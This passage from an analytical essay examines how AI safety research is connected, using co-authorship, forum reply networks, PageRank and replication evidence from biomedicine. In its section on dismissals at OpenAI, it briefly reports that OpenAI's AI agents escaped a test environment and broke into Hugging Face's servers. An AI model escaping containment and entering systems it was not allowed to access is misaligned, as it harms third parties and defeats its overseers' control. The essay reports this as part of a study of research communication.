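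Readers of this study therefore received METR's judgement without much of the evidence behind it. This is closer to exchanging verdicts, the rule that did worst in Assaad's simulations, than to sharing results. A reasoned report by experienced evaluators is still much more informative than a yes or no. But the missing evidence matters because METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at other labs, who might interpret it differently, cannot examine it.

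A co-authorship network would not show the contact between Anthropic and METR. The first review has three named authors, so it adds three ties, all within METR. The acceleration study lists only METR as its author, so it adds no ties. But METR's staff had read internal Anthropic documents for both, and for the second they had seen information that Anthropic withheld from its competitors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

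A lab's contact with outsiders can also be disputed. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

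OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's statement that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons. OpenAI also did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

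Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and point out that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had objected verbally to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was access to an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received this access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about how hard OpenAI's newest models are to monitor.

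The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in enough detail for anyone to check them, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's staff and METR were in close contact during the investigation. The conversations behind METR's public report do not appear in any dataset of papers, citations or forum posts.

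Balesni's work involved contact between rival labs because he was seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable, which includes ensuring that people can still read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Korbak and colleagues write that this required extensive communication with people outside OpenAI, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The companies may publish a joint statement if they reach an agreement, but a network map won't show that they talked if they don't reach one.

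Public data can also exaggerate contact on the same subject. Before joining OpenAI, the three researchers had started a position paper on monitorability with authors from across the industry. A paper like this with 40 authors would create 780 ties, many between people at competing labs, although some authors might have done little more than comment on a draft. The network would then show far too much contact for the position paper and none for the negotiations.

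Korbak and colleagues worry that their dismissals will make OpenAI's remaining staff afraid to work with outside safety organisations, and ask the company to state clearly what it permits. If staff do become more cautious, a co-authorship network would be slow to show it. Papers that came from earlier conversations would keep appearing for months, and ties from past papers would remain in the network as long as the corpus included those papers.

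### Knowledge that moves with people

Knowledge also passes between organisations through hiring. Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent group that studies misalignment. Between them, these three people have worked at four of the field's main organisations.

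Three careers can't show how common such moves are. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry, but this covers AI research in general and only moves into industry. In *What holds AI safety together*, a high share of the central authors changed jobs, which suggests that moves matter in AI safety too, once one allows for the effect of writing several papers.

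People who change employers may bring knowledge of what failed, which published papers usually lack. A researcher who has spent a year on an unsuccessful training method can steer new colleagues away from it without naming the experiment. In a bandit model, this would be an important link. But confidentiality agreements limit what people may share, and outsiders can't observe how much they do share. A co-authorship network records a move only if the person publishes in both places and both papers are in the corpus.

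People at separate organisations may also think alike because they share a background. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the overlapping communities concerned with existential risk from AI form one coherent "epistemic community", with clearly defined values and methods of producing knowledge. This seems to conflict with the students' picture of a trading zone between independent institutions, but both could be true. Researchers at rival labs may have read the same books, trained with the same mentors and used the same forums, while their employers keep the latest experiments secret. Secrecy would then make the labs less likely to copy each other's recent mistakes, but it would not add variety to the favourite approaches they might all have started with.

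## Who replies to whom on the forums

Researchers at rival organisations who never write a paper together may still argue with each other on public internet forums. Three forums matter most for AI safety. LessWrong is a general site about reasoning, science and AI that anyone can join, although moderators screen what newcomers submit. The Alignment Forum is much more selective. Its user guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, puts the number of members who can post and comment without review at 50 to 100. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It is open to anyone and covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI.

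LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum overlap a great deal. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum share a database, and everything on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong. Alignment Forum members can also promote posts and comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. Some authors post the same piece on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. A reply network built from the Alignment Forum alone would therefore miss non-members' LessWrong comments on the same posts. Adding the sites together would count some comments twice.

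Restricted membership can also keep researchers out of discussions of their own work. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability recalls co-writing a post there without being a member. The post was published from the other author's account, and the student could not reply to comments. A reply network would show ties from that discussion only for the account holder.

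### Ranking authors by the comments they attract

Matt Brooks, a fellow on a Future of Life Foundation programme about using AI to improve human reasoning, collected all EA Forum posts and comments from 2024 and 2025. Each comment counted as a link from the commenter to the post's author, and repeated comments gave the link more weight. Brooks then ranked the authors with PageRank, a method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages.

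PageRank gives an author a high score for attracting comments from people who themselves have high scores. With N users and the usual settings, a user's score is

0.15/N + 0.85 × (the sum, over everyone who commented on the user's posts, of that person's score × the share of that person's comments that went to the user)

Suppose there are only three users. Ben writes three comments on Ana's posts and one on Cai's, Cai writes two on Ana's, and Ana writes one on Ben's. Everyone starts with a score of 1/3. In the first round, Ana receives three quarters of Ben's score and all of Cai's, so her new score is 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.25 + 0.33), or 0.55. The calculation repeats with the new scores until they stop changing.

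| | Comments received | Score after one round | Final score | Final score if two of Ben's comments answered Cai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Cai | 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

Ben and Cai each received one comment, but Ben's final score is three times Cai's. The comment Ben received came from Ana, who has a high score and commented on nobody else, so all the score she passes on goes to Ben. If Ana had also commented on 99 posts by other people, Ben would have received a hundredth of it.

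On the EA Forum, Toby Tremlett had the highest score. Tremlett is the content strategist at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Brooks points out that making the forum a good place for discussion is Tremlett's job. Vasco Grilo and the blogger Bentham's Bulldog also stood out, scoring 8.9 and 6.2 times as much as the funder Open Philanthropy, which ranked 37th.

These ratios show some concentration, but they aren't extreme. If scores were inversely proportional to rank, so that the tenth author had a tenth of the top score, the second author would score 18.5 times as much as the 37th. A ratio between two chosen ranks also doesn't measure how much of the total the leading authors hold.

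Tremlett's position may partly reflect how PageRank weights newcomers' comments. The forum's welcome page, *New start here*, advises new users to begin by introducing themselves in a dedicated thread. Someone who does this and never comments again has sent all their comments to whoever posted the thread. If a staff member posted it, hundreds of short greetings could raise that person's score without any discussion of ideas.

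We also can't learn much about AI safety in particular from the ranking. Grilo often writes about animal welfare, and in one month "nematode" was a more popular keyword on the forum than "existential risk". Brooks separately grouped the posts by subject, at levels of detail from 2 to 60 clusters, so it should be possible to repeat the ranking for AI posts alone.

### Whom a comment answers

Brooks's rule credits every comment to the author of the post, even when it answers another commenter. If two of Ben's three comments under Ana's posts were really answers to Cai, crediting them to Cai would double Cai's score from 0.14 to 0.28, as the last column of the table shows.

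The rule does even more damage to measures of conversation. Consider four comments under a post by Ana:

| Comment | Tie to the person answered | Tie to the post's author |
|---|---|---|
| Ben comments on the post | Ben → Ana | Ben → Ana |
| Cai answers Ben | Cai → Ben | Cai → Ana |
| Ben answers Cai | Ben → Cai | Ben → Ana |
| Ana answers Ben | Ana → Ben | Ana → Ana |

Reciprocity is the share of directed ties that the other person returns. If each reply is counted as a tie to the person it answers, all four ties are returned and reciprocity is 100 per cent. If each reply is counted as a tie to the post's author, Ana's answer becomes a tie to herself, which network studies normally discard. Ben's and Cai's ties to Ana then appear unreturned, and reciprocity is zero.

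In a network built from any single post, all the ties point to the post's author, so reciprocity and clustering are both zero, however lively the discussion. They can rise only when people also comment on each other's posts.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) used the same rule to study Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, in the first 12 days after its launch. Only about 1 per cent of ties were reciprocated, which Price and colleagues took as a sign that attention mostly flowed one way. But their data included at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so an agent that replied to everyone who commented on its posts would have looked the same as one that replied to nobody. An account's PageRank correlated strongly (0.80) with the number of different agents that had commented on its posts, so a ranking like Brooks's probably depends mostly on that number.

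Crediting the post's author is still defensible if the aim is to learn who has seen whose work. Cai answered Ben, but had probably read at least some of Ana's post first. The best solution is to keep two networks, one of people who answered each other and one of people who commented under each other's posts. In both, the arrow runs from the commenter to the person whose writing prompted the comment, so information travels in the opposite direction. Ben's comment on Ana's post is evidence that Ben read Ana, but only Ana's answer shows that she read Ben.

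### Building a reply network from LessWrong

A public dataset from May 2026 makes it possible to build both networks for LessWrong. It contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments from about 20 years, and records which comment, if any, each comment replies to. Posts have about 20 comments on average, but the median is 4. About 26 per cent have none, and the longest discussion has 2,001.

A reply network takes four steps:

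1. Choose the posts and a short period, such as a single year, so that old and new ties don't mix.
2. Find whom each comment answers. If it has a parent comment, tie its writer to the parent's writer. Otherwise, tie its writer to the post's author.
3. Remove ties from people to themselves, comments with a missing author or parent, and automated accounts. On the EA Forum, for example, a program called SummaryBot is one of the more active commenters.
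4. Count the comments from each person to each other person, and use the count as the weight of the tie.

Selecting the posts about AI safety will be the hardest part, because LessWrong also has many discussions of psychology, philosophy and everyday life, and the dataset doesn't record a post's topic or whether it appeared on the Alignment Forum. Researchers could classify the posts by their text, or request more information through the public query interface that *GraphQL tutorial for LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum* describes.

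The dataset also leaves out "shortform" posts, brief notes that users publish without writing a full post. This could be a serious omission. In a December 2025 fundraising post, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, quotes a user who thought that most of the site's interesting discussion that September had taken place in shortforms, before moving back to posts.

The earliest years need separate treatment because LessWrong's oldest discussions date from before the site had threads, so comments appeared one after another even when people were answering each other. The procedure would count many of these answers as replies to the post's author. Conversation would then seem to become more mutual when threads arrived, even if people's behaviour had not changed.

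Forum software can strongly affect who replies to whom. *Hate networks revisited* (2011) compared political discussions on a Polish newspaper's website before and after a redesign that removed the reply button, so that users had to mention the person they were answering by name. The reply network was much weaker on the new site, where most comments did not address another user. The study suggests that these users might have been focused on their own views, but the missing button explains the change at least as well.

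### What to measure

Density will be low however LessWrong's users behave. The dataset has 22,139 commenters, who form about 490 million ordered pairs. Even if every comment had created a new tie, density could not exceed 0.002.

Density also depends heavily on whether the network includes occasional users. *Multi-layer network analysis of deliberation in an online discussion platform* (2024), a study of Reddit, dropped everyone who had written fewer than three comments in a community over eight weeks. This removed 64.3 per cent of users on average but only 26.8 per cent of ties. A community with these average losses would become almost six times as dense.

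Reciprocity would be more informative, because it could help distinguish discussions between peers from audiences responding to a few prominent writers. It needs to be compared with reciprocity on other forums, since many people online never get a reply. *Understanding how social discussion platforms like Reddit are influencing financial behavior* (2024) found that, in a Reddit network linking users to the people they answered, 28.5 per cent of users had received no response and another 12.9 per cent had never responded to anyone, so about two in five users could not have had any mutual ties.

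Clustering can be measured without regard to the direction of ties. A suitable null model would randomly rewire the ties while keeping the number of people each user is tied to. It would also help to count triangles that form within a single discussion separately, because three people arguing under one post are much weaker evidence of a lasting group than three people who keep meeting under different posts.

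On LessWrong as a whole, the five most prolific commenters listed with the dataset wrote 58,172 comments, or 6.4 per cent of the total. They make up about one in 4,400 of the people who have ever commented there. A forum with many writers can still depend on a few of them for much of its content, as the Alignment Forum did for its posts in 2022. The same calculation for AI posts in a single year would show whether AI safety discussion depends on a few people today.

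Overlap between topics is the most direct evidence on how isolated they are. Suppose 1,000 people comment on AI safety posts in a year, 200 of them on interpretability and 300 on AI governance. If people chose their topics independently, about 60 would comment on both. An overlap of 20 would suggest that the two groups avoid each other's discussions, or at least have little interest in them. Very active users tend to comment on every topic, so the null model should keep each person's number of comments and shuffle only which posts they commented on.

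The definition of a tie can also change how divided a forum appears. Price and colleagues built two networks of agents on Moltbook, one tying together agents who posted in the same community and the other tying commenters to the agents whose posts they commented on. They used the same algorithm to divide each network into groups. In the first network 35 per cent of ties crossed between groups, compared with 70 per cent in the second, so Moltbook might seem fairly divided from the first network alone but well mixed from the second.

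### The analysis nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have built a reply network for LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examines how discussion of AI risk on LessWrong has changed, but not who replied to whom. It notes that the forum has received little academic attention despite its influence.

*2022 and all time posts by pingback count* comes closest to a network measure. It ranks LessWrong posts by the number of links they received from other posts. The first post on its list for 2022 is "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a long argument that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. These links are more like citations than replies. They could show which posts later writers built on, which is useful because many influential texts in the field never appear in a journal. But a ranking of posts doesn't show which groups of people link to each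 other.

The lack of a study is a little surprising, because the data are public and the calculations are routine. Co-authorship networks show only successful collaborations, but a reply network could also show contact between researchers who would never write a paper together, since people often comment because they disagree. Comments also usually appear within days of a post, while citations can take months.

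### Readers who leave no trace

Most people who read a forum never write on it. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an earlier fundraising post, estimates that LessWrong's growth between 2017 and 2024 added about 20 million visitors, 70 million visits to posts and 100,000 comments, or 700 visits for every comment. Many of the visitors probably came once from a search engine and had no connection to AI safety, so the ratio among researchers must be lower. But even at 20 visits per comment, the reply network would leave out at least 95 per cent of researchers' visits.

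Some of the silent readers may be influential. Lightcone Infrastructure argues that ideas from LessWrong have heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five largest AI companies. Lightcone makes this argument while asking for donations, so it has a reason to overstate its influence, and its evidence is mostly anecdotal. It quotes Matt Clifford, who helped to organise an international AI summit, as saying that people in China wanted to discuss much the same list of risks as a LessWrong post would contain. Clifford did not know how much of the similarity came from the forum. Even so, someone who has never commented on the site may still have read it.

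The forums spread some posts to large audiences. Every Wednesday, the EA Forum emails its subscribers some of the previous week's best posts, and its front page favours posts that are recent or have many votes. *Follow and filter topics and an update to the community* explains that users can adjust the front page to see more or less of a topic.

LessWrong's front page used to work in a similar way, but has become more personal. According to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*, half of the list came from a recommendation system based on what each user had read before, and the other half was recent posts that nearly everyone saw. Lightcone Infrastructure has since added a personalised feed of posts and comments. Two researchers who open the site on the same morning may therefore see different things, though both will probably see the most popular new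 posts.

Researchers can share this exposure even when the reply network is very sparse. Suppose 500 researchers use a forum, and all of them read Ana's new post because it is at the top of the front page. If ten of them comment, the network gains ten ties out of 124,750 possible pairs, a density of 0.00008, even though all 500 have seen her result. If nobody comments, the network gains no ties. LessWrong has about 12,000 posts without comments, and some of them must have had many readers.

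The reply network also leaves out private contact. A researcher who finds a mistake in a colleague's post might send a message or mention it at lunch, especially if a public correction would be embarrassing. People who share an office have the least need to answer each other on a forum, so the network may show few ties between the people who are in closest contact.

Many AI safety researchers don't use these forums. They probably include most of the people who wrote the roughly 56,000 articles that ETO counted, many of whom work on problems such as robustness and may never have heard of LessWrong. Others discuss their work mainly on social media. In *AI discourse analyzed*, a follow-up to the EA Forum study, Brooks started with about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts that focused on AI and expanded the network through the accounts they followed. Following someone is a better sign of exposure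 than replying, because it shows an intention to read even if the reader never responds. But starting from hand-picked accounts biases the network towards well-connected researchers, as in Corm's database of papers.

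## Tests of network structure against results in other fields

None of the maps of AI safety records who turned out to be right. Two fields could have identical co-authorship networks even if most results held up in one and most were wrong in the other. To learn whether a network's structure makes a field more reliable, researchers need a measure from outside the network of which claims are correct. Agreement and citation counts can't serve as this measure, because members of a close group may agree with and cite each other even when they are mistaken.

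In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) compared the network structure of biomedical research with its results. No one seems to have made the same comparison for AI safety.

### Checking 51,292 claims

Danchev and colleagues studied claims that a chemical raises or lowers the expression of a human gene, which is how much messenger RNA cells make from it. They took the claims from a database that curators compile from journal articles. They checked these independently against L1000, a programme in which robots exposed many types of cell to thousands of chemicals at various doses and measured the effects. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common, from 3,363 articles.

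A claim counted as replicated if the L1000 results showed an effect in the same direction, whatever its size. Danchev and colleagues estimated the rate expected by chance by repeatedly pairing the claims with shuffled L1000 results, which matched about half the time. The real results matched 55.6 per cent of the time.

L1000 gave a statistically clear direction for only 41 per cent of the claims. Danchev and colleagues limited the rest of the analysis to these claims, because an effect that changes direction between cell types can't show whether a claim is right.

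| Support in the literature | Supporting papers, on average | Replication above chance | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 1 | 19.0% | 16.9–21.2% |
| Moderate | about 2 | 16.2% | 9.8–22.9% |
| High | 3.3 | 34.5% | 20.2–50.3% |
| Very high | 6.9 | 45.5% | 21.8–74.2% |

These percentages are relative to chance. Claims from a single paper replicated 60 per cent of the time, 19 per cent more often than the roughly 50 per cent expected by chance. Support from a second paper made no measurable difference to the replication rate. The most widely supported claims replicated 45.5 per cent more often than chance, or roughly 73 per cent of the time.

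Widely supported claims seem to have been sound from the start. The first paper got the direction right for 72 per cent of the claims that eventually gained high or very high support. Danchev and colleagues suggest that many single-paper claims arose by chance, and that researchers who later failed to confirm them didn't publish their results.

### Shared authors and central authors

Two papers on the same claim agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 per cent of the time when they shared an author and 88.9 per cent of the time when they did not. Danchev and colleagues then tested whether claims with more closely connected authors were also more often right.

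The two main measures of the authors behind each claim were social independence and centralisation. Social independence is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of papers, where overlap is the number of authors two papers share divided by the number of distinct authors across both. Centralisation is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to the number of papers each author wrote about the claim. It is 0 if every author wrote the same number.

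An example with four papers, each by three authors, shows how the measures differ.

| Who wrote the four papers | Social independence | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve different people | 1 | 0 |
| One person on all four, with two new co-authors each time | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The same three people every time | 0 | 0 |

Centralisation is 0 in the last row even though a single team produced all the evidence, so it can't identify dependence on its own.

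Danchev and colleagues compared these measures with replication for 2,493 claims that had at least two published findings and a clear direction in both the literature and L1000. The odds of replication were 0.36 times as high for claims from the most centralised communities as for claims from the least centralised. If 75 per cent of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, for example, 52 per cent of those from the most centralised would, which is hardly better than chance. The odds were 6.3 times as high for claims with the highest social independence as for those with the lowest.

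Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralised communities were about 45 per cent more likely to replicate than those from centralised ones. Widely supported claims studied only by a centralised community were about as likely to replicate as claims from a single paper.

This is good evidence that several papers by overlapping teams should count for less than the same number by separate teams. It is weaker evidence for the Zollman effect, because Danchev and colleagues measured who wrote the papers on each claim, not who saw whose results, and because Zollman had found no correlation between success and how unequally the links were spread.

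The measures in the 2018 preprint *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* concern repeated authorship rather than project size, so the findings also don't show that large organisations are unreliable, though the title might suggest it. A company with many separate teams could score well on both measures.

### Did outsiders choose the better claims?

The statistician Andrew Gelman questioned the study's causal conclusion in a blog post, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?* Outside teams may prefer to study claims that hold in many settings. Those claims would then have decentralised communities because they are more general, and encouraging decentralised work would not make other claims more reliable.

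Danchev and colleagues had partly allowed for this by including only claims with a clear overall direction in L1000 and adjusting for how much each effect varied between cell types, doses and durations. The penalty for centralisation remained, which makes it less likely that outsiders simply studied the most stable effects. But these steps don't account for everything else that might attract outsiders to a claim, such as unpublished results or a colleague's advice.

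Evans replied to Gelman that outside labs could hardly know in advance which claims were right. He thought it much more likely that labs decline to publish results that contradict their own earlier findings. Danchev added that if outsiders had merely avoided the unstable effects, the original teams should have got conflicting results when they studied those effects again. Instead, papers with shared authors nearly always agreed, but they were less likely to match L1000.

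That reply is partly persuasive, but a team that always uses the same cells and dose could honestly get the same result every time, even if it doesn't hold elsewhere. Danchev accepted that the findings show an association, not a cause.

Selective publication could also produce the pattern. Suppose outsiders test 100 true claims and 100 false ones. They confirm 80 of the true claims and, by chance, 20 of the false ones, and publish only the confirmations. Of the claims with a published confirmation, 80 per cent are true, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Outside confirmation is then a very useful sign that a claim is true, even though the structure of the community did not make the original claims more accurate.

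Whichever explanation is right, readers have more reason to trust results that separate teams have confirmed. But this study can't show that reorganising a field would improve its results, so anyone who wants to do so needs other evidence.

### A follow-up on genes

*A cautionary tale from the machine scientist* (Amaral, 2022) describes a follow-up by Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans on how genes affect one another. They used two programs to extract claims from the biomedical literature. The larger collection held about 496,000 claims from nearly 200,000 publications, but they could use only a small part of these in the final tests. As before, they compared the claims with results from the programme behind L1000.

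Claims were more reliable when more research communities had studied the same interaction, and less reliable when the supporting papers had overlapping authors and institutions or relied on the same earlier work. It therefore seems to help if many people study the same question separately, which is different from dividing a field into groups that each study their own question.

The follow-up extends the result to another kind of claim, but it is not a fully independent confirmation. Rzhetsky and Evans worked on both studies, so the two papers have an overlap of 0.5 by the first study's measure (two shared authors out of four). Any systematic error in the L1000 programme could also affect both. Both studies are observational, so outside teams may still have chosen the better claims.

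### Two experiments with people

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers decide who sees whose results. Two well-known ones seem to contradict each other.

In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for the highest payoff. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the task and reanalyses data from 232 of the games. In each of 15 rounds, every participant chose a point on a map, learned its payoff, and saw the choices and payoffs of three network neighbours. The landscape had several peaks, so a group could settle on a good point and miss the best one.

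Mason and Watts compared eight networks, in which the average distance between two participants ranged from 2.20 steps in the most efficient to 3.87 in the least efficient. Groups in networks with shorter paths consistently earned more, even on complex landscapes. This contradicted an earlier simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, in which poorly connected groups did better on complex problems in the long run.

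The experiment doesn't test density, because everyone had three neighbours and so every network had 24 links among 120 possible pairs, a density of 0.20. The networks with shorter paths were also less clustered, and less clustered networks had done better in Zollman's simulations too. The result therefore conflicts with the idea that slow communication helps, but not with Zollman's findings on density and clustering.

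Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, varied density much more. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each student made 72 attempts, combining three ingredients at a time. Certain combinations unlocked new ingredients along one of two paths, A or B, and further progress eventually required the third ingredient from each path.

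In 12 of the groups, each student saw the other five students' results after every attempt. Each of the other 12 groups consisted of three pairs, and students saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, students took turns visiting another pair for three attempts before returning to their own.

| | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found the third ingredient on path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
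| Found the third ingredient on path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the two arrangements were equally good, a difference as large as the one in the last row would occur by chance in only about one in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups did better at first, but they soon converged on one path and, on average, stopped improving after 35 attempts. Students usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so they had little reason to return to the less rewarding path.

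Isolating the pairs did not guarantee that they would follow different paths. In three of the five partially connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same path, so they had nothing to combine. The later visits were also essential to the design because they let students combine what separate pairs had found.

### Why the experiments disagree

Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the tasks. On Mason and Watts's map, a participant could jump from any point to any other, so one lucky guess could move a group off a poor peak. In the remedy task, a student had to find the earlier ingredients on a path before reaching the later ones, so switching paths meant accepting worse scores for a while. The task also rewarded diversity by design, because nobody could get past the third level without ingredients from both paths.

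The effect of network structure may also depend on how people copy each other. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 agents working on the same kind of problem under two copying rules. Inefficient networks did better on complex problems when agents copied the best performer among three contacts, while efficient networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among the three. Under both rules, agents switched only if the other solution scored higher than their own.

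This could explain Mason and Watts's result, since their participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbours shared. But the explanation is tentative, because nobody recorded the rules participants followed.

Later studies found similar results. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, an experiment based on a data science competition, groups with inefficient networks did better in every trial, both in their best solution and on average. Participants adopted a solution only if it was better than their own, which is closer to copying the best performer. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), inefficient networks did better when agents mostly copied each other, while highly connected networks did better when agents mostly worked together on new solutions.

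The variety a group starts with can matter more than its network. A study by He and colleagues repeated Mason and Watts's task with groups of 16 AI agents, all running the same language model. By default, the agents tended to begin at the centre of the map, and the network made no significant difference to their payoffs. When the researchers added a one-sentence instruction to choose the first point at random, shorter paths did help. Adding this instruction raised payoffs by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight networks.

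None of this directly tests Zollman's mechanism, in which a group abandons a good option after an unlucky result. In both human experiments, the same choice always gave the same payoff, so trying a solution once showed its true value, though participants could still fail to find the best one. The remedy task does support the broader idea that groups with fewer links can progress more slowly at first but do better in the end.

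### An independent check for AI safety

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for independent verification in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None supported its central claim by citing a replication by another team, a third-party audit, or an external red-team study, in which outsiders deliberately try to make a system fail.

Ten papers are too few to show that verification is rare. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers with verification runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. If one alignment paper in five had verification, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 11 per cent of the time. Navaie coded all the papers alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is in progress.

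The pilot is also unlikely to detect replications that other teams carry out after a paper appears, because it records only what the paper itself cites. Navaie would have to search later publications to find those replications. The result still indicates what readers can rely on when a paper first comes out, which is often when other researchers decide whether to build on it.

A test like the one by Danchev and colleagues would need many comparable claims, with several papers on each. Research on training methods is one possible source. For example, several papers might report that a certain method makes language models give fewer harmful answers. An outside team could apply the method to models released after those papers and record whether harmful answers fell. With enough claims, the team could check whether the success rate varied with how much the original authors overlapped.

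Finding enough claims would be a serious obstacle. If claims replicate 73 per cent of the time when separate teams support them and 60 per cent when overlapping teams do, the study would need about 200 claims of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. In the biomedical data, 89 per cent of claims had support from only one paper, so they could not be used for this comparison. If AI safety is similar, the team would have to start with several thousand claims.

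Limited access to code and data is another problem, because outsiders often can't rerun an experiment without them. Only one of the ten papers in the pilot met Navaie's standard for transparency and disclosure. METR's reviews at Anthropic avoid this problem because METR's staff can see unpublished material, but a few detailed reviews of one company can't show how network structure affects reliability across a field.

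Asking an AI system to predict which results would replicate takes fewer resources than repeating the studies, but it may not work. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports on three systems that predicted human experts' judgements of scientific claims. The systems had modest success at matching the spread of those judgements, but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Even perfect predictions of the experts' judgements would be a poor check, because the experts may share the beliefs that the test is meant to examine.

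Some of the field's most important claims cannot yet be checked. An experiment on current models can show whether a training method reduces harmful answers now, but not whether it will keep working on much more capable systems. Theoretical arguments about such systems are even harder to check. Any test of network structure would therefore mainly cover empirical AI safety research, and its result might not apply to groups such as the alignment foundations writers on the Alignment Forum.

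## Why the maps disagree about density and isolation

A test like that would also need a reliable description of the network, but the existing maps of AI safety seem to contradict each other. *What holds AI safety together* found over 95 per cent of authors in a single component. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, and called the structure "deeply insular".

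Both findings can be true because a component includes everyone connected by any chain of ties, while homophily measures the share of ties that stay within a group. In the joined triangles from the six-person example, everyone belongs to one component even though six of the seven ties stay within an institute. A single tie between two groups is enough to join them, so they form separate components only if homophily is 100 per cent. At 83.1 per cent, about one tie in six crosses between the fields.

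Roytburg and Miller's figures suggest that their network has a large component spanning both fields. Within seven steps, 40.0 per cent of pairs of safety authors and 29.5 per cent of pairs of ethics authors can reach each other. If nearly all these pairs are in the same component, it contains at least 63 per cent of safety authors (0.63² = 0.40) and 54 per cent of ethics authors (0.54² = 0.295). We would then expect 0.63 × 0.54, or 34 per cent, of cross-field pairs to be connected, and 33.8 per cent are. At this distance, whether two authors can reach each other depends mostly on whether both are in the component, and hardly at all on their fields.

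The two studies also cover different people. The students mapped a canon of AI safety papers, so their map could hardly have shown a split between safety and ethics.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Corpus boundary | Period | What counts as a tie | Who or what is dropped | Null model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers | 2012–2022 | None (similar text) | Blogs, reports, books and transcripts | Not applicable | Five text clusters |
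| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters rich in safety papers, in three areas | Until 2021 at the latest | Citation | Papers outside the eight chosen clusters | None reported | Robustness is the most cohesive area |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Mostly peer-reviewed papers | Until late 2023 | None (terms that occur together) | 2,400 of 2,783 candidate papers | Not applicable | Four clusters of terms |
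| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | Joint paper | Authors with one paper | Shuffled labels, rewired ties | 83.1% of author ties stay within a field |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Two ethics conferences; safety papers and preprints | Until July 2025 | None (mention of the other field) | 19 papers without full text | Not applicable | 75% of ethics and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field |
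| *What holds AI safety together* | 200 papers chosen by hand | 2015–2025 | Joint paper | Nobody | None reported | Over 95% of authors in one component |
| Brooks | EA Forum posts and comments | 2024–2025 | Comment on someone's post | None reported | None reported | A few authors attract far more attention than the rest |

Only two of the seven studies map co-authorship, and they differ in almost every other respect. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the researchers they map and how much from how each map was made.

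### Which papers count

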